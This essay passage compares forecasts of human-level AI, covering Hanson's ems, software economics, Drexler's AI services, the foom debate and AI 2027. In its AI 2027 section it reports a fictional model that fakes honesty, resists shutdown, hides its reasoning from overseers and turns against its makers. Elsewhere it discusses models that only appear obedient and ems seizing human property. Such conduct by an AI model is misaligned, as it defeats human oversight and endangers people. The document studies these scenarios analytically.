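Caplan estimates that about 2% of the book is about biological humans, and he thinks half of it should have been. Hanson claims to avoid the question of whether ems are conscious, but Caplan suspects that he has already decided they are and has therefore lost interest in humans. Hanson replies that very little happens to humans in the em era, so giving them equal space would have made the book very short. Caplan finds this bizarre, because in Hanson's own scenario humans become fabulously rich people of leisure almost overnight. Caplan wants to know how many children they have and what happens to their politics and religion. He is right, because readers who doubt that software can be conscious will care mainly about the humans, and Hanson could have applied the same standard theories to them.

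Hanson's conclusions about humans follow from the wage and growth arguments. Humans can't earn a living, so they all have to retire at once. But they start out owning all the capital, and if the economy doubles every month, their wealth roughly does too. Anyone with no savings, insurance or share in someone else's wealth would starve. In 1994 Hanson was already advising readers to diversify their assets. He also advised governments to tax uploads and compensate the losers if voters demanded action, rather than ban uploads outright.

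Ems might simply take the humans' property. Hanson hopes they won't, because both groups would depend on the same laws and financial institutions, much as workers today don't rob pensioners. Caplan objects that em generations pass very quickly. If each has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating the humans, and about 100 generations fit into one human year, the chance for the year is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

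or roughly 40%. The result is sensitive to the number of generations. At 1,000 times human speed and 25 years to a generation, only 40 generations fit into a year, and the risk is 18%. The formula also treats each generation as a fresh roll of the dice, although a habit of respecting property might well pass from one to the next. Hanson's reply was that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and no guarantee. After the two men debated in October 2016, he commented on Econlib (2016) that he had meant to put the chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year at 30% at most. That is a very high figure for a scenario in which humans are supposed to be comfortable retirees.

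If ems are docile, Caplan expects humans to stay in charge and live splendidly. But if ems are as human as Hanson thinks, Caplan expects them to do terrible things to the first generation of humans they meet.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Sandberg suggests that critics could make progress in such disputes by looking for the smallest change in the assumptions that would radically change the outcome, instead of arguing about the whole scenario. If ems are as docile as Caplan expects, the wage argument gets stronger, because nobody refuses a low wage, and the growth argument stays the same. Hanson would have to drop only his predictions about marriage, religion and clan politics. Free editing of ems, which would take away Hanson's evidence from psychology, has much the same effect. An effective worldwide limit on copying would undermine far more of the scenario, because ems would then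 be scarce, skilled ones could charge for their skill, and the supply of workers would again limit growth.

The wage and growth arguments depend on workers that are cheap to copy, but those workers don't have to be emulated brains (ems). Sandberg calls copyable human capital "economic plutonium" and expects it to cause radical economic growth whether it takes the form of ems or other AI.

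## What follows if human-level AI comes from ordinary software, or from one breakthrough?

After drafting *The Age of Em*, Hanson wanted to work out the consequences of the accumulated-software hypothesis in as much detail as he had given the ems. In this hypothesis, programmers keep writing programs until the programs can do nearly every job, without anyone ever copying a brain or discovering a single key to intelligence. He had already argued about the single-breakthrough hypothesis at length on his blog in late 2008.

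### The plan, and what came of it

Hanson assumed as a baseline that future software will not differ fundamentally from the software of the past seventy years. When he announced the grant, he said he would describe the economics of software in much more detail than usual, then use standard economic models to see what happens as the software sector slowly grows to take over the economy. For this he needed production functions, which are formulas that relate a product's inputs to its output. In a software firm, the inputs are programmers, tools and old code, and the output is working programs.

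The cost models that Hanson planned to collect in the first year relate a program's cost to factors such as the range of tasks it covers, the number of earlier attempts at it, and how much its surroundings vary. For example, a payroll program for one country costs less than one that must handle the tax rules of fifty. In the second year he would apply the models to nearly human-level AI, focusing particularly on the task of writing more such software. This task matters more than most because if programs become good at programming, every later program gets cheaper. He set aside the third year for talks, papers and perhaps a book. According to George Mason University's *Proposal Budget Summary*, the money would pay for just under four months of Hanson's time each year, plus an assistant, until May 2019.

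He also published a challenge. Anyone who thought the software that eventually does nearly all jobs would differ from today's in foreseeable ways should describe the difference in words a software engineer or an economist would understand. This was a good request, because nobody can derive a price or a wage just from the claim that AI will be different. A useful answer would have been that future software will be enormously expensive to create and very cheap to adapt to new tasks, which is roughly the trained-model hypothesis. Commenters on the announcement responded differently. One pointed out that software now counts as capital, like a printing press, while a full AI would count as labour, so Hanson's models would have to handle a machine that moves from one category to the other. Another thought that deep learning, the technique of training large neural networks, did not differ fundamentally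 from existing practice.

The book does not seem to have appeared, and neither does the full comparison with the em scenario. As late as 2025, Open Philanthropy's page about the grant listed no result, only an extra $12,910 added in 2017 to cover an increase in the university's charge for releasing Hanson from teaching. His publications from those three years include blog essays on how kinds of software differ and on how lumpy AI progress is. He also studied the automation of American jobs with Keller Scholl. The essays contain good arguments but none of the production functions he had planned, so the accumulated-software hypothesis still lacks anything like *The Age of Em*. However, its main consequences are not hard to derive.

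### Why unfinished software pays and unfinished ems don't

In an invented example, an insurance office employs 100 clerks, whose work consists of ten tasks that take equal time. Programmers automate one task every five years. The first tool lets 90 clerks do the work of 100, so the office will pay up to ten salaries for it, which can fund the second tool. After 25 years the office needs 50 clerks, and after 45 years it needs ten. Anyone who plots these numbers can predict decades ahead when the office will need no clerks.

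Now suppose engineers try to replace the same clerks with ems. When they have modelled nine-tenths of a brain correctly, they have nothing to sell the office, which still employs 100 clerks. A drug company might buy a model of part of a brain, but that market is small compared with office work. Once the last tenth works and the hardware is cheap enough, the office may need no human clerks.

Selling unfinished versions pays for further work, whereas investors in brain emulation must wait for the finished product. Outsiders can also judge from sales and prices how far the technology has come, so governments and workers can adjust while most people still have jobs. If unfinished emulations are worthless, outsiders have to rely on what the engineers tell them about brain scans.

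Gradual progress can still lead to a sudden loss of jobs. Suppose insurance becomes so cheap once half the tasks are automated that people buy twice as much. The office then needs 50 clerks for the old volume and another 50 for the new, so it still employs 100. If demand keeps growing like this, employment stays flat until a program takes over the tenth task, and then it falls to zero. An analyst who watched only the number of clerks would have no warning. The share of tasks that programs perform is a better measure because it rises steadily throughout.

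A gradual transition can also be fast. The programmers in the example could automate one task a month, and the office would still pass through every intermediate stage. Hanson's baseline implies a slow transition only because he assumed that the costs of software, as well as its structure, would stay as they were in the past.

### Brain code and written code

Hanson thought ems might still be useful in a world run by accumulated software, since they would run on the same computers as other programs. In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, he treats the contents of a human brain as another kind of software and tries to work out which jobs each kind would win.

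His explanation starts with the limits on storage in a brain, where tissue takes up space and uses a lot of energy. Evolution never separated the program from the machine it runs on, so to give an animal a new mental ability, it had to grow more tissue, delete an old ability, or find a more compact way to do what the brain already did. Over hundreds of millions of years, this favoured *abstraction*, where one general system does the work of many similar special ones. It also left everything in the brain connected to everything else, so nobody can separate the part that does arithmetic and sell it on its own.

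Programmers have almost unlimited computer memory to work with. When they need something new and can't find an old program to edit, they write it from scratch. They keep the new code *modular*, with few connections to other code, so that a change in one place doesn't force changes everywhere. This is quick, but programmers put only limited effort into organising the whole. The code therefore *rots*, becoming more fragile each time someone adapts it to new conditions, until it is easier to start again. People also become less flexible with age, but Hanson sees little sign of rot in the much older systems they use to learn.

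Hanson infers a division of labour from this. A brain uses all of itself even to add two numbers, so written code is far more efficient for small, simple jobs. It also suits jobs that change quickly, because the code would soon need rewriting anyway. Brain code does better at broad, stable jobs, especially those that require coordination with many others. In a large company, for example, programs would match invoices and schedule deliveries while ems decided which markets to enter. Work near the top of an organisation tends to be broader and to change more slowly than work near the bottom, so Hanson expects brains to handle high-level decisions and written code to handle the details.

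Hanson suggested testing his theory on software that other software writes, which he calls "code-cubed". If the theory is right, this code should be even more modular and worse organised than what people write, and should rot faster. His example is the compiler, a program that translates what programmers write into instructions for a machine. When programmers change the original, they run the compiler again rather than patch its old output. A reader who knew the field confirmed that people rarely edit automatically generated code by hand. This is weak support, though, because running a compiler again takes almost no effort, so programmers would do it even if the output were well organised.

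People who expect brain-like software to lose often say that other software could avoid human biases, remember more reliably and be easier to modify. In *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, Hanson replies that these supposed advantages apply equally to familiar kinds of software. Yet when he polled his Twitter followers in August 2017, only about a quarter expected brain-like software to lose badly to familiar software. Most respondents expected both to lose to some new kind. Hanson thought they based this only on a general belief that the space of possible software is huge. He added that a new kind would start at a disadvantage because nobody would have invested in it yet, while human minds already fit the languages, firms and laws around them.

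His followers' vague belief now looks like a fairly good guess. Large trained networks don't fit either of Hanson's descriptions. Like brains, they are tangled and hard to divide into useful parts, but nobody has to scan a brain to make one. Since they learn from human writing, they also fit human language and institutions much better than he expected of a newcomer. In the essay on brain code, he covered this way of making software in one sentence, writing that people generate "a few parts" of artificial code by statistical analysis of large datasets.

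### Drexler's comprehensive services

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a similar world of many separate programs, but he started from AI research rather than the history of software. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler 2019), a set of slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico, presents the idea as a chain of questions. AI systems come from research and development, and they perform tasks, eventually including any task that humans can perform. Research and development is itself a collection of tasks, so AI will automate the work of improving AI. The result will be a range of services that covers practically everything, including the creation of new services.

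In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that this kind of recursive improvement doesn't require any system that improves itself. One program might propose designs for a translation system, another might train it, and a third might test it. The finished translator would contain none of these programs. It could know more chemistry and history than any human, since that would improve its translations, and still only translate. Drexler thinks that developers would gain little by combining these functions in a single agent that rewrites itself and pursues its own goals, and that such an agent would be harder to build.

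Drexler's model shares the modular structure of Hanson's scenario but not its economic assumptions. Hanson assumed that the costs of software would stay much as they had been, while Drexler's model makes no assumption about pace and allows automated research to become extremely fast. His model is also partly a recommendation. He thinks developers should build services because they are safer, although he accepts that people could misuse them or use them to build the dangerous agents he wants to avoid.

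In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson (2019) pointed out that Drexler's claim was about the lumpiness of tasks, while Hanson's own arguments had been about the lumpiness of innovation. Tasks are lumpy if one system has to do a large range of them because splitting them up would be inefficient. Neither kind implies the other, since thousands of small steps could lead to a single enormous system, and one sudden insight could improve a thousand small programs at once.

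Drexler's critics mostly questioned whether separate services would perform tasks as well as a single agent. Peter McCluskey gave the example of a request to cure cancer. Humans would have to break it into narrower goals and check each one, which might delay the cure by hours or months compared with an agent that pursued the goal directly. Rohin Shah expected services to come first and a unified agent to outperform them at most tasks later. He argued that in deep learning, a single system trained on a whole job had tended to beat an assembly of designed parts. Another critic thought that services needing the same mental abilities would merge for efficiency.

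Hanson compared these critics to Marx and Engels, who expected every industry to end up with one monopolist. Economists have since found that a firm usually does better to buy what it needs than to make it, unless it must coordinate the item closely with its main decisions or can't easily specify it in a contract. This is why most scholars don't expect even unregulated firms to grow without limit. Hanson thought AI systems would have a lot of internal structure too, and that beginners in software regularly underestimate how hard it is to build something large without it.

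Shah has turned out to be closer to the truth about tasks. Reviewing his own report four years later, Drexler wrote that his abstract model still fitted well, but that language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but a single model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He conceded that this significantly weakened his claim that a unified system would be too complicated to build, and that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought. But he noted that companies adapt general models to particular jobs with extra training and instructions, so general ability had made specialised services easier to create. None of this shows whether innovation is lumpy, which is what matters for the single-breakthrough hypothesis.

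### A company that takes over the world

In 2008, Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who then shared a blog with him. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. All industries use tools to improve other tools, and sometimes a set of tools improves together unusually fast. UberTool believes it has found the best such set in history. It plans to sell almost nothing and use each improved tool to improve the rest, until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Yudkowsky answered that the company would need something on the scale of the invention of human brains. He added that he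 would distrust an UberTool that talked about return on investment, because people who really believed in such a plan would not act that way.

Under the single-breakthrough hypothesis, human-level AI comes from a program that is good at designing programs, rather than from ordinary software tools. An insight lets one team build a system that does AI research as well as the team itself. The team runs many copies, which soon produce a better version, and that version finds the next improvement sooner. Rival teams still work at human speed, so they fall further behind every week. If nothing stops the process, one system ends up more capable than everyone else combined.

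If human-level AI comes from one breakthrough, clerks keep their wages and the economy grows at its usual rate until shortly before it happens. Afterwards, nearly everything depends on the goals of the system or whoever controls it. Hanson could predict the wages of ems because competition would constrain how employers and workers behave, but a single dominant system has no competitors, so economics is much less useful for predicting what it will do. Yudkowsky insisted that dominance need not be a disaster, because a mind more powerful than any other could leave people alone if its goals gave weight to their happiness.

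This is also why the two men's disagreement matters in practice. If there will be one main system, it makes sense to work on keeping its values from drifting. With many systems of similar ability, Hanson argues, that work would not prevent a general drift in values without strong global governance of AI, which he thinks would be hard to achieve.

Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closer to UberTool than anyone else. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that a team build computer tools and use them to build better ones. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with video conferencing, email and hypertext. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and his team had dispersed. Hanson concluded that even brilliant tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

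Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He used *recursivity* to mean the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next round of work. A mouse saves an engineer some time, but the engineer designs the next device with the same brain as before. A self-improving program, by contrast, becomes a better designer.

### The lumpiness argument

Hanson's case against one dominant system has four premises. The least controversial is that a system can dominate only if it gets far ahead before anyone catches up.

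He then claims that a team can get that far ahead only by finding an unusually large lump of progress. If progress consists of thousands of small steps, different teams find different ones and copy each other, and the leader is never more than a few steps in front. During the debate Hanson listed other things that affect the size of a lead. Information leaks and shared standards reduce it. It also shrinks when teams need inputs from one another, because the winner's gains then also benefit the rivals that supply it. A lead grows if each win makes the next one easier. He noted that one form of life had eliminated all trace of any others on Earth, while farming and industry produced much less one-sided results. He thought the main reason was that information had become harder to keep secret.

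The best-supported premise is that innovation rarely comes in such large jumps. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, Hanson cites records of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800. The biggest jumps account for a small part of the total improvement. He says the same of tools, since most of the value of what workers and companies know lies in many specific skills.

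Hanson's favourite measure is how often researchers cite a paper. If you divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the results are distributed in nearly the same way in most fields. A paper with 50 citations in a field that averages 5 is about as unusual as one with 200 in a field that averages 20. Hanson says the few most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, even in mathematics, which people associate with great theorems.

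Finally, AI has to resemble other kinds of innovation. Hanson thinks it does, because he believes that minds are intelligent because they have many tools, none of them fully general. He suspects that people who disagree base their picture of intelligence on someone like the mathematician John von Neumann, who seems so far above ordinary people that they conclude he must have been better in about five important ways rather than 100,000 small ones.

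Lumpiness also affects how early people should start preparing. Suppose human-level AI is on average 200 years away. If it depends on a single breakthrough that could come at any time, the chance is about 0.5% each year, or roughly 5% over the next decade, which is high enough to justify some work now. If it depends on a great many small steps, it might take between 180 and 220 years, and the chance over the next decade is practically zero. The 200 years is an illustration, but in 2019, before the general language models of the 2020s, Hanson did think human-level AI was at least a century away.

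Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero was a counterexample, because it learned the board game Go without human knowledge of the game and played better than the version that used that knowledge. Hanson replied that one big earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed, although two in a row would be stronger evidence. Yudkowsky then asked what could change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending". Hanson proposed checking whether citations in recent machine learning are unusually lumpy, as they should be if the field's progress is. He expected they wouldn't be, but gave no data.

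This was a fair answer to Yudkowsky's question, but citations are a poor measure of how lumpy progress is. Hanson acknowledged, though he thought it unlikely, that a paper's citations may depend on its rank within its field and not on the size of its advance. Every field would then have the same curve, however lumpy its progress. But the curve is so similar from field to field that we probably can't use it to tell a field on the verge of an atomic bomb from one that improves a little every year.

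One of Hanson's readers raised a second difficulty with the bomb in a comment. Physicists and engineers made many small improvements, each of which left the largest possible nuclear explosion at zero, but together they raised it to 22 kilotons. Small ideas can therefore add up to a sudden result if the unfinished versions don't work, as with Hanson's own ems. So he is wrong if he means that only a lumpy idea can cause a sudden jump.

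Hanson's argument can still hold if rivals are close behind. A team that crosses a threshold after thousands of small steps will probably have competitors that need only a few more. Its advantage then depends on how fast its system improves before they cross too. Suppose the lead is six months. If the system doubles its abilities once a year, it will be about 1.4 times as capable by the end of that lead as it was at the start. With a doubling every month the factor is 2⁶ = 64, and with a doubling every week it is 2²⁶, or about 67 million. Hanson and Yudkowsky could agree about the size of every idea and still disagree about whether the leader would dominate, because Yudkowsky expects something like the last of these numbers.

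### Did human brains cross a threshold?

Yudkowsky's best evidence that such speeds are possible is human evolution. When Hanson brought up Engelbart, Yudkowsky asked how Engelbart's case differed from the two earlier times something had taken over the world. He presumably meant the first life and the first human minds, since he ruled out farming and industry. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts. Evolution made the change in a few million years, a short time for evolution, yet humans now decide whether chimpanzees survive. If a modest change in brain design can have that effect, a modest change in a program might too, without anyone having to find an enormous insight.

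Hanson accepts the facts but explains them differently. He told AI Impacts that a human who grew up without culture would not be much more capable than a chimpanzee. He thinks humans pulled ahead because they could accumulate innovations from one generation to the next. To do this, our ancestors had to watch someone closely, relate what they saw to their own bodies, and move precisely enough to imitate it. Language also helped. Each of these abilities was a moderate improvement on something chimpanzees already do, and together they passed a threshold. Hanson said that evidence of an important architectural difference between human brains and those of other primates could change his view of intelligence.

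His explanation supports much of Yudkowsky's argument. In it, a few small, unremarkable improvements led to humans dominating the planet, and the outcome for chimpanzees is practically the same whether the cause was better brains or better imitation. But no single human took over. The power came from very many people copying each other's discoveries over thousands of generations, which is much more like Hanson's community of tool builders than like one machine in a laboratory.

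The comparison is least reliable on secrecy. Chimpanzees could not catch up by watching humans, because they lacked the ability to learn that way. A laboratory that falls behind can read its rival's papers, hire its engineers or steal its code. One team could therefore cross a threshold as important as the one our ancestors crossed and still lose its lead, unless its system improves much faster than the secret spreads.

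## What follows if human-level AI is a trained model that can be copied?

Hanson wrote *The Age of Em* about machines that nobody had built, but millions of people already use trained models. To play out the trained-model hypothesis, we can ask what would happen if these models became good and cheap enough to do nearly every job.

Developers make such a model in stages. They first train a neural network to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, then to follow instructions, and then to complete tasks such as coding problems, where a program can check the result. Training GPT-4, a model from 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Training produces a file of weights. Its owner can load the file onto as much hardware as they can afford, and every copy starts with everything the model learned in training.

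### What carries over from the ems

An employer with a digital accountant can make ten thousand copies of it within hours, whether the original came from a brain scan or from training. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Dwarkesh Patel imagines Google with a million AI software engineers, each as good as its best engineers today. Because the cost of training is spread over all the copies, he thinks it would be worth giving them several doctorates' worth of knowledge and a close familiarity with every system the company runs. Like Hanson, he expects employers to copy whole teams that work well together.

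The argument about wages is simpler here because it doesn't depend on a contract lawyer being willing to work for very little. A trained model may refuse a task, but its owner doesn't have to pay it and can try to train the refusal away. Patel concludes that filling a role will cost as much as the computing it requires. The expensive roles are then those where more computing keeps producing better decisions, rather than those that need rare talent.

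Employers may still pay well above the cost of hardware and power. Suppose training a model costs $10 billion, and a copy uses $2 of hardware and power for each hour of work. If the developer expects to sell 5 billion hours of work (about 570,000 copies running non-stop for a year), it must charge $4 an hour to break even. If a rival then publishes the weights of an equally good model, anyone can run that model for $2 an hour, and the developer never recovers the $10 billion. A human accountant can't live on $2 or $4 an hour, so the difference matters mainly to the developer and its customers.

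Hanson could assume strong competition because he expected ems from about 1,000 different humans. But only a few companies can afford to train the best models, so the price they can charge depends on how far ahead the leader is. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Questions about the Future of AI*, Patel asks whether a lead of six months or more is these companies' only protection from competition. If it is, he suggests, the profits may go to the owners of data centres or the makers of chip components.

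*AI 2027* also contains much the same trade-off as Hanson's book between the number of copies and the speed of each. More copies are not always a good substitute for faster ones. Patel wonders how much is lost when a problem is divided among many copies, since no single copy sees all of it.

### What does not carry over

Hanson draws much of his detail about ems from research on productive people. Trained models write like people, but they have no families and don't get tired, so this research is a poor guide to what they will do. Kokotajlo and colleagues reason from the training process instead. A model acquires whatever tendencies earned it high scores, which may include presenting its results in the best possible light. Developers write rules for the model, but they can't check whether it has learned to follow them or only to appear to. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that researchers don't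 agree on what goals such systems would have, and they call their own detailed account speculation.

Hanson's reason for hoping that ems would leave human property alone also doesn't apply to a model that owns nothing, because it has no savings for the law to protect.

Copying a trained model raises different questions about identity. Unlike Hanson's plumber, the copy has no earlier life to lose, and its memory may be a separate file that its owner can erase. Whether it has experiences remains open, but nobody needs to find workers who are comfortable with spurs. Hanson's trick with the sealed safe also becomes easier. The safety team in *AI 2027* asks a model to assess a plan, erases its memory, and asks again with a different account of who wrote the plan. If the answers differ, the team has reason to distrust both.

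The largest difference from ems is in editing and merging, which Hanson mostly ruled out. Developers already retrain their models, and in *AI 2027* one developer updates a model's weights every day. Patel imagines a central model that absorbs what all its copies have learned, through written summaries or direct changes to the weights. If this merging works, a copy that exists for only an hour could, unlike a spur, add to what all later copies know.

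But a model that is easy to change may still be hard to change in exactly the way its owner wants. OpenAI has compared training a model to training a dog. An employer who tries to make a model more obedient may only make it better at looking obedient.

Finally, a free em owns her labour, while a trained model belongs to whoever paid for the training or bought it from them. In the earlier example, 2,000 ems earned $10 million in wages. If copies of a model do the same work, that money goes to the owners of the weights and the hardware. Hanson expected wages to make up a growing fraction of world income, and this change in ownership alone reverses that conclusion. The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that if production no longer needs people, societies have less incentive to care about them, and those who already hold power become harder to displace.

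### A company with no people in it

Patel's essay is mainly about how companies would use these abilities. He says he means descendants of today's language models, not emulations of existing humans. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, knows most of what happens there only through filtered reports. Patel imagines replacing him with a model and the company's 30,000 middle managers with copies of it. The copies could review every code change and handle every negotiation, then pass what they learn back to the central model. Patel thinks Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on computing for this executive, since a single good strategic decision could be worth billions.

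He also uses a puzzle from the writer Gwern Branwen. An exceptionally good company could in principle copy itself until it had taken over every market, but none does. Branwen answers that companies consist of people, who can't be copied. An automated company could copy its whole staff and way of working into a new industry, so the best ones would spread much as successful organisms do.

The ability to copy a trained model bears on Hanson's argument that firms have good reasons not to grow without limit. Patel cites the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that companies exist to avoid the costs of doing everything through the market. If copies of one model understand each other almost perfectly, coordination inside a company gets easier and companies should grow. Patel doesn't conclude that one company must absorb the whole economy, because a company's plans can drift away from what customers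 want, and it finds this out through its profits and losses.

The essay's weakest claim is that copied managers would have no aims that conflict with the company's. This is true only if the original model's aims match the company's, and Patel himself expects a worse conflict between executives who know everything and shareholders who know practically nothing. Copies also share the original model's blind spots. Disagreement among thirty thousand human managers is slow and annoying, but it sometimes prevents a mistake.

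Patel was only 25% sure that his sketch was roughly right. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who helped him develop it, later told him they expected human-level AI to take another three decades. They could still help him work out the consequences because those don't depend on when it arrives.

### How *AI 2027* gets from coding to superintelligence

*AI 2027* puts a company of this kind inside an AI developer. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. Scott Alexander, who had reviewed *The Age of Em*, rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The group wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working out a specific story is valuable even if that story is unlikely.

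The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose competitors are three to nine months behind. By late 2025 it is building data centres that can train a model with 10²⁸ operations, about 500 times as many as it took to train GPT-4. It concentrates on models that help with AI research, because a company that automates its own research can pull ahead. It starts with coding, because a program can check whether code works.

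In March 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-3, which codes better than the best human engineer, partly because of how it was trained. Developers give a model extra time, or let many copies work together, until it finds better answers than it normally would. They then train a new model to give those answers immediately, and repeat the process. Human engineers now mostly manage teams of copies and choose which experiments to run. OpenBrain uses its unlimited supply of AI coders to build exercises that teach Agent-3 to choose experiments too, and by August the company has a model that surpasses humans at every part of AI research.

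| Date in the scenario | Model | Copies | Speed compared with a human | Research multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | not stated | not stated | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | not stated | not stated | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 200,000 | 30 times | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 250,000 | not stated | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 300,000 | 50 times | 50 |

A multiplier of 4 means that OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in four weeks without AI. The 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do as much coding as 1.5 million of the best human programmers (the equivalent of 50,000 working at 30 times normal speed). Research goes only four times faster because experiments need time and chips, however many programmers there are. The multiplier also leaves out the other half of AI progress, which comes from extra computing power and doesn't speed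 up. In June, when the multiplier is 10, overall progress is therefore only about five times faster than normal (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5).

Meanwhile, Chinese spies steal Agent-2. By August the leading Chinese company is two months behind and has a multiplier of 10, while OpenBrain's is 25. At those rates, each month adds 15 months of ordinary progress to the gap. China wants an arms control treaty, but American diplomats aren't interested.

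The danger in the story comes from what OpenBrain rewards. It trains Agent-4 mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and only a little to be honest, and in many subjects the training can't distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest. Agent-4 ends up with the goals of continuing its research and avoiding shutdown, and with hardly any concern for people. It also no longer reasons in English. Instead, it passes long lists of numbers from one step of its thinking to the next, which can hold more than a thousand times as much information as words but which humans can't read. *AI 2027* concedes that leading companies had apparently not yet adopted this technique. If models still reasoned in mostly honest English at that stage, people would notice bad intentions more easily and the story would be more hopeful.

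The two endings diverge in October 2027, after a whistleblower reveals evidence that Agent-4 is working against its makers. A committee of company and government leaders must decide whether to keep using it. In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 for fear of losing to China, and the AI systems eventually kill almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down, and OpenBrain builds models that remain under human control and whose reasoning people can read. Both endings start from the same technology and international rivalry, and they differ mostly because of this one decision.

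Kokotajlo and colleagues gave 2027 as the single most likely year, though they thought a later date more likely than not. They also thought progress within 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they describe. At the slowest pace, the nine months between the superhuman coder in March and superintelligence in December would become almost four years, and the committee would have much more time to deliberate.

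### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much slower change. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They distinguish between the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations. A new language model is an invention. An insurer that wants to use it for claims needs a product built around it, and then has to reorganise its claims department. Faster invention doesn't by itself speed up that reorganisation.

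Safety concerns slow adoption where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 examples of software used to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they might commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also describe a tool that Epic, a medical software company, sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already found.

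Organisations also have to change before they benefit. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little at first. The large gains came when they redesigned their factories around production lines and retrained their workers, nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. That figure is old now and describes chatbots that respond to questions, so it is weak evidence of how quickly firms would adopt AI that could do a whole job.

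Their most important reason is about how AI systems learn. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle, with better cars gathering better data, but this took more than two decades because developers couldn't let bad cars practise freely on public roads. Much of an organisation's knowledge isn't written down, so a model would have to learn it on the job, perhaps separately in each company. Some knowledge comes only from trials on patients or changes to economic policy, and no society will let AI developers run as many of those as they like.

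As machines take over tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move to other work, especially specifying what AI systems should do and checking that they do it. They don't think this requires giving the systems perfect values, since engineers already use audits, restricted permissions and automatic shutdowns to control machines they don't fully trust. The market can also reward safety. Waymo, the self-driving company with the best safety record, did well, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety.

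The comparison with electricity is less convincing for human-level AI than for the AI of 2025. An electric motor couldn't help redesign the factory. A firm that hires a good accountant doesn't need to rebuild its offices, because she adapts to how the firm works. An AI that learned as well as she does would remove many of the costs that slowed electrification. If what the AI learns can be copied, slow learning also has to happen only once. A self-driving system may take 20 years to develop, but its owner can then install it in every suitable car that regulators allow.

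In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, challenged six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. The first was that AI will be adopted slowly. The others included the claims that progress has speed limits and that people can control AI without giving it suitable goals.

### Where the two camps agree

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that it was hard to find middle ground between the two views. Two months later, they and colleagues published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which lists eleven points on which they and their opponents agree. They report that the essay grew out of a workshop in July, where participants from both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

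The essay in the magazine Asterisk defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything humans can, including learning and working with others, at least as well as the best humans but faster and more cheaply. Both camps agree that AI will be a normal technology until something like this exists. Until then, they expect that people who lose one task to a machine will mostly be able to switch to another, and that industries will automate work gradually. They also agree that if developers built and deployed strong AGI within ten years, the result would not be normal.

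Both sides thought AI systems might match or beat expert humans on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. They also wouldn't have been very surprised if AI systems still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. None of them expected strong AGI before 2029. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. When *AI 2027* appeared, their medians were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for the other two. Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years.

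The other six agreements are mostly about policy. They include that nobody should let current AI control nuclear weapons or other critical systems, and that governments should watch for companies that automate AI research in secret. The two sides support some of these measures for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor want controls that work even if an AI has bad goals. Their opponents also want such controls but expect them to fail against systems much more capable than people, so they consider it essential to get the goals right.

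The essay is unusually useful as a comparison of rival scenarios because it rules out a lot of supposed evidence. If both camps expected high test scores, we can't use those scores to decide which camp is right, and the same is true of a badly booked flight. Neither is diagnostic evidence, in the first section's terms. Kapoor and colleagues were still working on measures that would distinguish the two futures.

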